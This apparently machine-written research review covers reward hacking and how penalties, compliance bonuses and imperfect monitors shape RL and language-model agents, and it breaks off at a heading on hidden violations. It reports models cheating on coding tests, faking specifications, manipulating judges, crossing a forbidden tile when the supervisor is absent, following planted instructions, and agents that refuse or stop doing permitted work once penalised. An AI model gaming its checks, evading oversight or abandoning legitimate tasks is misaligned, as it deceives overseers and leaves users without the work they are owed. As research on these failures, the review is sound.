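Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The definition counts reversals that training would never encounter, such as a dishwashing robot that neglects the dishes to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the condition too restrictive, and argues that a definition should exclude proxies that were never reasonable and specify how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. The theorem therefore doesn't estimate how often hacking will happen. It does show that almost no simplified reward can be certified as safe, so Skalse and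 colleagues recommend restricting the agent's policies or limiting how strongly training optimizes the proxy.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured what happens when training does push harder. They sorted faulty proxies into three kinds:

| Kind of error | Their traffic simulation | The courier |
|---|---|---|
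| Misweighting: the right quantities with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | A penalty of only 3 for crossing the lawn |
| Ontological: a different quantity for the same idea | Average speed instead of commute time | A penalty for muddy wheels instead of for crossing |
| Scope: the right quantity measured in too few places | Speed measured only near a junction | A camera that covers only the front lawn |

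The last error also prevents a monitor from detecting some violations. Pan and colleagues built nine proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak and insulin treatment, and for the video game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each proxy, increasing the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, and then scored the agents on the true reward.

In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the decline came with a sudden change in behaviour, which the paper calls a phase transition. The clearest example involves self-driving cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged. This let the many cars already on the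 motorway go faster, which raised the average speed. But the cars on the slip road were stuck, so the average commute became much longer.

A designer who watched only the smaller agents would have had little warning. Checking whether the proxy and the true reward were correlated would not have helped much either, because they were positively correlated in most of the cases with hacking. Pan and colleagues also tried to flag bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they reported performed close to chance on at least one task.

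Whether all five cases count as failures depends on which reward is treated as the true one. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. The larger agents lowered the risk but used more insulin, and many patients would not call that a failure. The other four cases, all with sudden changes, do not depend on this choice.

### Do stronger language models hack more?

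Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, expect reward hacking to get worse as language models improve. They argue that any score compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and strong training finds whichever is easier to produce. They describe an escalation from exploiting surface features, such as length or flattery, to faking the reasoning behind an answer, manipulating the judge, and finally tampering with tests or tools. They also cite evidence that learned hacks can develop into broader misbehaviour. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, conclude from 26 anecdotes, most newly collected from the researchers involved, that modern models have not solved the old problems and can make them worse. Anecdotes can show that such failures still occur, but not how their frequency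 changes with capability.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that stronger models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they hack more often. The coding company Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except in OpenAI's GPT family. Tests on the ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, except in Anthropic's Claude models. In software tasks run by the evaluator METR, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same setup.

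*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend. It gives coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then scores their programs on both the visible tests and a hidden set. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The strongest models had a smaller gap between the two scores, though it was never zero.

The studies probably disagree partly because they measure different things. A weak model can have a large gap on *SpecBench* simply because it writes code that handles only the cases it has seen. A stronger model can close that gap by programming better, even if it is just as likely to cheat when it can't solve a task.

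*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, with ways to cheat built into each. In most combinations of model and game, the models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. A stronger model may therefore hack less on a fixed set of tasks because they are easy for it, and start hacking again on harder ones.

Asking models for honest work has had little effect on reward hacking in these tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points on average, but raised it by 8.3 points for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

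A larger reward model is not always harder to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one had been altered to exploit the reward model. On average, the models ranked the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

### Errors in published driving rewards

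The proxies that Pan and colleagues studied were faulty on purpose. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for accidental errors in 19 published papers on self-driving cars. They propose eight checks that a designer can make:

| What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A penalty for changing lanes, even to avoid a pedestrian |
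| Wrong order of preference | A crash halfway to the destination returns more than staying parked |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | The reward favours driving even with frequent crashes |
| Loopholes that agents learn | A car circles to collect a reward for progress |
| Missing outcomes | Nothing for the comfort of passengers |
| Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
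| Tuning by trial and error | The designer adjusts the weights until one agent drives well |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out the discount factor |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly included shaping rewards. Knox and colleagues examined eight of those in detail, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy.

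For nine papers, they could calculate the return of particular trips. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway than to one that stayed parked. The other two ranked these trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes each reward would tolerate. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

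G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful courier trip returns 10, staying put returns 0, and a trip that injures a pedestrian returns −10. The courier then breaks even if it injures someone on half its trips. A trip with an injury would have to return −9,990 for the courier to break even at one injury in 1,000 trips.

Under all nine driving rewards, a car would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old is estimated to. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where that standard is unfair, but the other eight were not.

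A designer might justify a low penalty by arguing that an untrained agent facing a realistic one will learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start training from a policy that already drives well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the final reward still matches the intended tolerance for risk.

Most of these checks need no training runs, but designers usually find loopholes by watching trained agents. Some are also hard to complete. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can verify by hand that a driving reward never encourages bad behaviour. It calls for automatic checks that would search for dangerous situations.

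### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

All eight groups that described their reward design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it, adjusted the reward and tried again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% did the same. They then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small game.

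The agent lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of participants added shaping.

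When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had a best policy that did the task properly. With food and water in opposite corners, only 47% did, even though each reward consisted of just four numbers.

The main cause was that participants rated each situation separately and forgot that rewards add up. One participant chose a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though the values seem reasonable as a ranking of situations. An agent that stays by the water collects 0.3 on every step, while one that goes for food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

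Many participants also tuned their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues used three standard algorithms to retest every reward each participant had tried. For 15 of the 22 participants they could assess, an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one algorithm. This is a lenient test for overfitting, since the earlier reward had to do better with only one of the three.

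A larger experiment without human participants supports the conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so they were almost unrelated. All of these results come from one small game, so the figures may not carry over to other tasks. Still, a designer who raises a penalty until one agent obeys should test the penalty again after changing the algorithm or the discount factor.

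### Satisfying a specification emptily

A courier that stays at home obeys the rule "ring the bell before you enter" because it never enters. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and a reward for compliance can encourage it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *SpecRL*, which trained language models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that proves a program does what its specification promises.

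For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a useful specification states that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. A model can also write "ensures true", which the verifier accepts because it holds whatever the program does.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a test of whether a specification rules anything out. They ran each program, replaced its correct outputs with wrong ones, and measured what share of the wrong outputs the specification rejected. The reward had four stages, and a model had to pass each of the first three to reach the next:

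| Specification | Readable code | Compiles | Verified | Rejects wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ensures true" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A serious attempt that fails verification | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A verified one that rejects three in four | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

The empty specification "ensures true" earns more than a serious attempt that fails. If serious attempts earn 0.875 when they pass and 0.20 when they fail, a model has to pass about 44% of the time to earn as much on average as it would by writing "ensures true" every time. Even after training, the best model's specifications passed verification on only 10.4% of single attempts at the main benchmark, so a model with that pass rate would earn more by always writing the empty specification.

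Huang and colleagues closed this loophole by giving a total reward of zero to vacuous specifications, and also to answers that changed the program or told the verifier to assume something without proof. They didn't test these safeguards separately, so their results don't show how often a model would have used the loophole. They did test two of the reward's stages on a smaller model. Without the score for rejecting wrong outputs, the share rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, that share rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning began.

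The zero applies only to specifications that the training program recognizes as vacuous, so one that disguised "true" as a complicated formula would still earn 0.50. The fix is also harder to apply to tasks where doing nothing is sometimes correct. If the courier's designer gave a compliance bonus only for completed deliveries, the robot would have less reason to stay at home on ordinary days. It would also have less reason to do so when roadworks left the lawn as the only way to the door, even though staying at home would then be correct.

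## Do penalties and compliance bonuses work in experiments?

Even when a penalty makes obeying the rules the best policy, agents may not learn to obey them. In recent experiments, some agents trained with penalties almost stopped doing their tasks, while others broke fewer rules and did their tasks as well as before. The clearest failure was in NormGym, where Li and colleagues trained small neural networks to run errands under rules they had not been told.

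### Networks that learned to wait

NormGym contains 50 rules, or norms, of four kinds. They govern where the newcomer may go (for example, everyone must leave through the left door), when it may move, where it must queue, and which seats its group may use. The norms are arbitrary, so an agent cannot know them in advance. In each episode, the newcomer has to reach a target, such as a counter or a chair, and then leave. It earns 10 for each goal and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for each collision it causes, and 20 for each norm violation.

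Li and colleagues chose 20 so that a single violation would cancel the reward for both goals. Ignoring discounting, typical episodes would have these returns:

| Episode | Return |
|---|---|
| Both goals in 40 steps, no violation | 16 |
| Both goals in 30 steps, one violation | −3 |
| Waiting for all 100 steps | −10 |
| Both goals in 30 steps, two violations | −23 |

The best policy is to finish the task and obey the norm, as the designers intended. But an agent earns more reward by waiting than by finishing with two violations, and an untrained agent commits far more than two. Suppose the norm allows movement only on even-numbered turns. An agent that picks at random among four moves and waiting breaks this norm on up to 40% of its steps, which lowers its reward by up to 8 per step on average, compared with 0.1 for waiting.

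Li and colleagues trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps. They used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each action, and tried a smaller and a larger network. These are the results on the layout where the networks had trained, with half credit in task success for reaching one goal:

| Network | Penalties | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
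| Smaller | None | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Smaller | Violations and collisions | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Larger | None | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Larger | Violations and collisions | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Each row covers 150 test episodes, so the smaller network's joint success rose from 10 episodes to 12. The penalties raised the share of its completed tasks that were free of violations, from 10 of 150 to 12 of at most 16, but it completed far fewer tasks. With the penalties, both networks waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they only waited. About 64% of episodes still included a collision.

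With penalties, the smaller network reached the goal while following the norm only when the norm was about where an agent may go, which depends just on the square it enters. Neither network reached any goals under norms about timing and queueing.

Li and colleagues added a bonus of 6 for each step towards the current goal and a penalty of 6 for each step away from it. Task success rose to 39.0% for the smaller network and 54.7% for the larger one. Joint success barely changed for the smaller network, at 8.7%, and fell to 7.3% for the larger one. One likely reason is that the shortest path in every test episode breaks the norm, so rewarding shorter distances to the goal first draws the agent towards a violation.

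The cause of the waiting is somewhat uncertain. Li and colleagues removed the violation and collision penalties together, so either could be responsible. They also tried only one size of penalty. They trained each network once per norm and reward, so it is unclear how much the results depend on chance.

### Knowing the rule and following it

The three strongest language models that Li and colleagues tested did much better in the same community, without any training on its rewards. Their instructions listed the rewards and penalties but not the norm. Before the test, each model spent 200 steps among the other agents, where it could see who was punished for what. Claude Opus 5 did best, with a joint success of 55.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 24.0%. Four smaller language models scored between zero and 3.3%, worse than either of the trained networks.

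When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose to 90.7%. Most of its failures therefore came from not knowing the rule. The models learned mainly from their own punishments and little from what happened to others. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents then made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without being punished, but GPT-5.6 Sol revised its belief only after its own next penalty.

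The small networks could not read a rule, so this comparison does not show that they would have obeyed a stated one. A stated rule would also have been less useful to them, because each network trained on a single norm that never changed. Their difficulty was finding behaviour that achieved the goals without incurring the penalties.

Li and colleagues also tested a compliance bonus. They trained a small language model with a reward of 1 for each action that lay on an efficient, permitted route. On norms it had not trained on, the model chose such an action 55.7% of the time, up from 26.0%. Yet in full episodes, where it had to discover the norm and then obey it throughout, its joint success rose only from zero to 2.0%, or 1 of 51 episodes. When they also rewarded the model for judging correctly whether other agents' moves broke the norm, joint success reached 13.7%.

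### Why a penalty alone stops an agent

Li and Shi (2026) obtained better results in *RLVP* by combining penalties with a reward for the outcome. Li works at Pine AI, which has an interest in the method's success because its assistant makes phone calls and manages accounts for users. Such an assistant must not call outside business hours or keep calling someone who does not answer, even if doing so would settle a dispute sooner.

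Their method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. Suppose each attempt's reward is R = O + βP, where O is the outcome, P is a score for conduct along the way and β is a weight. The spread of rewards within the group is then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(P) + 2β Cov(O, P)

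When every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero, leaving only β²Var(P). Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail, and one of them also deletes files and loses 1 point. The average score is −0.25. The destructive attempt is 0.75 below the average and the other three are 0.25 above it, so the model learns to avoid deleting files even though it hasn't yet fixed a bug.

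This also explains how a penalty can stop an agent from acting. As long as every attempt fails, trying earns no more reward than doing nothing. If one of the other three attempts did nothing, its reward is also 0.25 above the average, so training makes doing nothing more likely.

Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step. They compared five rewards, with three training runs for each. When the only reward was a penalty for steps that the checker rejected, the model's success rate fell to essentially zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid errors was to attempt nothing. When they added credit for progress, one run recovered fully, but the other two still collapsed. No run collapsed under the three rewards without a penalty.

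The courier would also learn to wait if its designer removed the 20 points for a delivery, because any trip would then lose points and staying at home would be the best policy. In NormGym, by contrast, waiting was never the best policy, but the networks learned to wait before they found anything better.

An agent can also avoid a rule by giving up the actions it governs. When Li and Shi trained a model on airline customer service with general rules such as "confirm before calling", it soon stopped making the calls its tasks required. Rules from the airline's own policy did not have this effect, but training with them never beat training on the outcome alone. The remaining difficulty was working out what each customer wanted, which no simple rule could check.

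### Penalties beside an outcome reward

In the full method, a program checks every action against fixed rules. When an action breaks a rule, the program penalizes the words of that action rather than the whole attempt. It also gives credit for actions that fulfil a duty, such as reading a file before changing it. The training software scales these scores separately from the outcome reward so that neither overwhelms the other.

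On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, models trained only on outcomes learned to do the work but broke a rule in nearly every episode. Models trained with the full method did the work about as well and broke no rules in nearly all episodes. Both results held for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Li and Shi then used TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward and counted destructive commands as violations:

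| | Outcome reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The model took about three times as many productive actions, so it did not become safer by doing less. But it rarely finished a task under either reward, as Li and Shi acknowledge. The result shows that a penalty can make an agent do less damage while it fails, but not whether a capable agent would give up a destructive shortcut that works.

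*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) comes closer to answering this, because its agents could already do the work. The tasks always had a permitted solution, and a program checked exactly for violations. One model trained on task reward alone. Another lost reward whenever its run contained a violation. Both models, and the model they started from, reached the minimum goal in every attempt, but they differed in how often they did so safely when their permissions were restricted:

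| Model | Safe completion |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 72.9% |
| Trained on task reward alone | 25.0% |
| Trained with the penalty | 91.7% |

Training on task reward alone reduced the model's existing compliance, and adding a penalty improved it. When given wider permissions, the model trained with the penalty used the extra resources to do more authorized work than the original model, so it had not simply learned to hold back.

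A bonus for compliance can work too. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) wrote rules for tool use in a form of temporal logic and computed a compliance score from each transcript. Using that score as a reward raised accuracy by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 points on task patterns the model had not trained on. Following the procedure is part of getting the right answer in these tasks, so the bonus and the task reward the same behavior, which makes this an easier test than a rule against a shortcut that would earn more task reward.

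### Credit, demonstrations and fading

Li and Shi found that penalties combined with an outcome reward were unreliable on their own. Without both credit for compliant actions and demonstrations, training no longer consistently produced agents that followed the rules and completed the task. Without credit, the models learned compliant behaviour more slowly and less steadily. Credit helps because a penalty only discourages a bad action, and the agent may replace that action with another bad one or with nothing.

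A reward cannot reinforce an action that the agent never takes. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions stated the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a success rate of zero. After a single demonstration, the model succeeded on all the test tasks.

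*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) reports a similar dependence on demonstrations. A simulated robot had to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its sensor gave the same reward for covering dirt with a rug. Trained on that reward alone, the robot covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each piece covered or still held at the end, and mixed demonstrations of correct cleaning into every round of training. The robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two pieces. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards its original level.

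This was a small test on one fixed layout. Osei writes that the final robot abandoned no dirt, but the paper's figures show a remaining cost of 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have been holding one piece of dirt when time ran out.

Li and Shi's method ends by fading out the penalties and credits once the agent complies. In one set of file-handling tasks, agents trained with constant penalties and credits began adding unnecessary compliant steps, and fading prevented this. Fading is safe when breaking the rule brings no advantage, as Li and Shi say is true of the rules they study. With a rule like the courier's, fading the penalty would bring back the incentive to cross the lawn.

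### Safe routes that training never finds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small safety tests, so that language models could play them as text. In one test, the short route to the goal crosses a tile that carries a punishment only when a supervisor is present. A safety score that the agent never receives counts every crossing. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward.

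The visible reward rose during training, but the safety score lagged. The smallest models ended with a safety score near zero. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached a visible reward of about 25 and a safety score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a safety score of about 25. Before training, none of the models had such a gap between the two scores.

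Çağatan and Zhao attribute the crossings to poor exploration. The models read the map well enough to find the short route at once, training reinforced it, and they never tried the safe route. This can explain why a model crosses in front of the supervisor, but it is a weaker explanation for crossings when the supervisor is away, because those carry no penalty and save time. A model that explored thoroughly would find that crossing while the supervisor is away earns the most reward.

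The boat-race test is a clearer case of failed exploration. Models received reward for passing arrows in the right direction and learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At the two larger model sizes, this earned about 22, while completing laps would have earned up to about 50. The models never completed a lap during training, so training had no completed laps to reinforce.

In a third test, smaller models learned to walk into water, which ended the episode. They lost a point for every step, so they lost fewer points by dying quickly than by searching for the goal for a long time and failing. The designer of a penalty therefore has to watch for agents that end the episode early as well as agents that wait.

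Çağatan and Zhao tried giving separate credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, giving them a longer history of their own moves and rewarding randomness in their choices. None of these removed the failures, though the prompt to explore delayed the unsafe route. Çağatan and Zhao did not try demonstrations, which had worked for Li and Shi's model when rewards alone had failed.

### Using violations as bad examples

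A designer can also use a rule checker to choose training examples. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, worked with agents that handle banking, travel and office tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions, such as an email with a request to send money to a stranger. Yu had an 8-billion-parameter model attempt the tasks many times. A program derived from a written policy checked whether each action was allowed, and Yu sorted the attempts by the results.

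The obvious approach is to train the model on attempts that succeed without a violation. Yu compared this with a second stage, in which the model also learned from pairs of attempts, one to imitate and one to avoid:

| Training | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Imitate successful attempts | 30.8% | 35.4% |
| Imitate successful attempts without violations | 28.8% | 40.2% |
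| Also avoid failures that contain no violation | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Also avoid failures of any kind | 20.2% | 45.1% |
| Also avoid attempts that contain a violation | 10.3% | 39.9% |

Selecting compliant successes added little, because most successful attempts were already compliant. The large gain came from showing the model its own violations as examples to avoid. About 55% of the failures of any kind happened to contain a violation, which fits the intermediate result in that row. Training on pairs of attempts did not help by itself, since violations remained at 31.9% when the bad examples were free of violations.

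The average for completed tasks doesn't show that the agent avoided some permitted actions. In the run that Yu broke down by task, success on travel tasks that required changing something, such as adding a calendar event, fell from 64.3% to zero, while success on similar office tasks rose from 12.9% to 23.7%. In banking, permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. The model had seen many forbidden transfers in training but none that the checker accepted, partly because the checker also refused some legitimate ones, so it had no evidence that transferring money was ever allowed.

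Examples of permitted use did not always keep a model from abandoning that use. Yu's collected attempts included 25 legitimate calendar events in travel tasks, but the trained model still stopped creating them.

In a separate airline test, a model trained in a similar way made no changes to the database in 60 simulated conversations, so it broke no rule about changes. It still completed 31.7% of the tasks, compared with 21.7% for the original model, because the correct outcome in some tasks is to leave the database alone. The model it had started from, which had already had other training, completed 40.0%. A designer who compared only violations and task success with the original model would have seen improvement in both and missed that the agent had stopped making changes.

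### When the instruction crowds out the request

An agent that gets a bonus for compliance may follow the rule but neglect the task. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained language models on requests with added instructions that a short program can check, such as a minimum length or a list of words to include. The reward depended only on whether the model followed these instructions, not on the quality of the answer.

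An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on a standard instruction-following test, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on a harder test with unfamiliar instructions. But its score on AlpacaEval, which measures the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required certain words, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The model repeated the required words in bold, over and over, and never worked on the problem.

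This is the counterpart of the Lean model that attempted no proofs. In both cases the reward depended on following the rule but not on doing the task. Under such a reward, the easiest way to comply is to do nothing if the rule forbids something, or only what the rule demands if it requires something.

Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second score from a reward model trained on people's preferences. An answer that followed an instruction gained 1 point if the reward model rated it highly and lost 0.5 if not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the scores for following instructions fell back to 86.1 on the standard test and 30 on the harder one, so most of the gain on unfamiliar instructions disappeared. The reward also still favored following an instruction over answering the question well. If an instruction is worth 1 point, an answer that follows it but ignores the question earns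 0.5, while a good answer that misses the instruction earns nothing.

*IFDECORATOR* (2025) closes that gap by rewarding an answer only if it passes every check and also fulfils the purpose of the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that such remedies have the drawback of needing a second model to judge answers throughout training. The judge can also make mistakes that the checking program would not, which takes away some of the appeal of checkable instructions.

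### Why some experiments succeeded

The table compares the main experiments. For hidden norms, terminal commands, restricted permissions and cleaning, the first figure in each pair comes from training without the rule signal. For planted instructions and checkable instructions, it comes from the model before the training being tested.

| Setting | Rule signal | Effect on violations | Effect on the task |
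|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden norms, smaller network | Penalties for violations and collisions | Joint success 6.7% → 8.0% | Success 100% → 10.7% |
| Terminal commands | Penalty on each destructive command | 3.71 → 0.66 per episode | Success 12.2% → 9.7% |
| Restricted permissions | Penalty on each run with a violation | Safe completion 25.0% → 91.7% | Minimum goal always reached |
| Tool procedures | Bonus for following the procedure | Compliance up 17.5 points | Accuracy up 38 points |
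| Planted instructions | Violations as examples to avoid | 37.2% → 10.3% of runs | Success 35.5% → 39.9%, but some travel tasks fell to zero |
| Cleaning robot | Penalty and demonstrations | Dirt covered: 2 → 0 pieces | Dirt delivered: 0 → 2 of 4 pieces |
| Absent supervisor, largest model | Penalty only under supervision | Safety score about 15 below visible reward | Visible reward rose to about 40 |
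| Checkable instructions | Bonus for each instruction followed | Score on unfamiliar instructions 25.5 → 44.6 | Answer quality 33.5 → 21.3 |

Exact checking seems to help. In one of Li and Shi's experiments, the model judged its own conduct in place of the fixed rules. It caught every violation and only about 6% of its alarms were false, yet violations stayed at 0.94 per episode, compared with 0.38 under the fixed rules. But exact checking cannot explain the whole pattern, because NormGym detected every violation and its networks still failed. Monitors that miss violations cause further problems.

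Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule made a large difference in NormGym, but agents often break rules they have read. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested agents under pressure to finish office work. Almost all violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, and in most of the runs examined the agent had written the rule down first. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents acting on behalf of patients read the guidance on consent in 76% of runs but still often acted without consent. Neither benchmark trained agents with penalties, but both show that there is a lot of room for penalties to improve compliance even when agents can see the rule.

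The best explanation for the mixed results is that some agents completed the task while following the rules early in training and others did not. The model in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* did both in 72.9% of attempts before training began, so there was already compliant behaviour to reinforce. Li and Shi supplied demonstrations, as did Osei. In contrast, the NormGym networks started from random moves, and the boat-race models never completed a lap. In the protected-file task, the model had the rule in its instructions and a program checked its actions exactly, but it learned nothing until it saw a compliant example.

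Early success is not enough if the reward leaves out part of what the designer wants, as in the cases of the supervisor's absence and the flower-shop answer. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn where a rule stops applying, as the missing calendar events show.

These experiments also differ in their models, training methods and penalty sizes, and none of them varied visibility, exactness and early success separately. NormGym would be a good place to do so, because Li and colleagues already have a planning program that completes every task without a violation. They could give the networks demonstrations from this program, keep the penalty at 20, and see whether the networks still learn to wait.

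## What does a penalty teach when some violations go undetected?

So far, the courier's monitor has flagged every crossing of the lawn and nothing else. A real camera misses some crossings and raises some false alarms. Let d be the probability that it flags a crossing, and f the probability that it wrongly flags a permitted trip. If each flag costs λ and the camera never flags a robot that stays at home, the average returns are:

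| Behaviour | Average return |
|---|---|
| Permitted route | 10 − fλ |
| Across the lawn | 14 − dλ |
| Staying put | 0 |

The permitted route beats the lawn when (d − f)λ is above 4, and it beats staying put when fλ is below 10. False alarms shrink the difference in expected penalty between obeying and crossing, so the penalty has to be larger. They also limit how large it can be before even an obedient robot does better by staying put.

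| Crossings flagged (d) | Permitted trips flagged (f) | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | Above 20 |
| 20% | 10% | Between 40 and 100 |
| 20% | 15% | None |
| 90% | 70% | None |
| 1% | 0.5% | Between 800 and 2,000 |

With d = 0.2 and f = 0.15, no penalty makes the robot take the path. It crosses the lawn if λ is below 70 and stays at home if λ is above 70.

A penalty can work only if the false alarm rate f is less than 10/14, or about 71%, of the detection rate d. That is why, in the last two rows, a camera that catches 90% of crossings is useless while one that catches 1% is good enough. A designer who makes a monitor flag more readily can raise d and still end up with a monitor for which no penalty works.

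### Severe penalties for rare detections

The idea that a severe penalty can make up for rare detection comes from the economics of law enforcement. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) traces it to Gary Becker's 1968 work. Misconduct is no longer worthwhile once the expected sanction exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if the sanction is large enough. This has limits for people, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, but the designer of an AI agent writes the reward and can set the penalty λ as high as they like.

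However, training does not always respond to the average return. Group Relative Policy Optimization usually subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. *TAP* (2026) points out that once a penalty dominates the spread, making it larger hardly changes the result. Groups in which no attempt is penalised still favour the risky action.

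The courier shows how much this can matter. Suppose the camera flags 20% of crossings and raises no false alarms, and λ is 50. Crossing then returns 4 on average and the permitted route 10. In a group of four trips, three cross the lawn and one takes the path. These are the standardized scores that the permitted trip receives:

| Crossings flagged | Probability | Score with λ = 50 | Score with λ = 400 |
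|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| One | 38.4% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Two | 9.6% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Three | 0.8% | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −0.56 |

Training makes the permitted route less likely, even though its average return is higher by 6. When the camera flags nothing, the three crossings each earn 14 and the permitted trip earns 10. Dividing by the small spread of these rewards gives the permitted trip a score as low as a flagged crossing's, though it earned only 4 points less than the others. Multiplying the penalty by eight barely helps. Without the division, the permitted trip would average 4.5 points above the group's mean when λ is 50, and training would favour it.

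In *TAP*'s experiments, penalties were rare for a different reason. An agent that acted without checking usually wasn't penalized because nothing went wrong. The effect on training is the same as when a monitor misses most violations. Even with negative rewards four or eight times larger, most episodes in risky settings still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely checked before acting. *TAP* proposes an objective that gives more weight to the worst outcomes. A designer could also leave out the division by the spread, or find a monitor that flags most violations, so that most groups contain a penalty.

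### When a hidden violation is the best option

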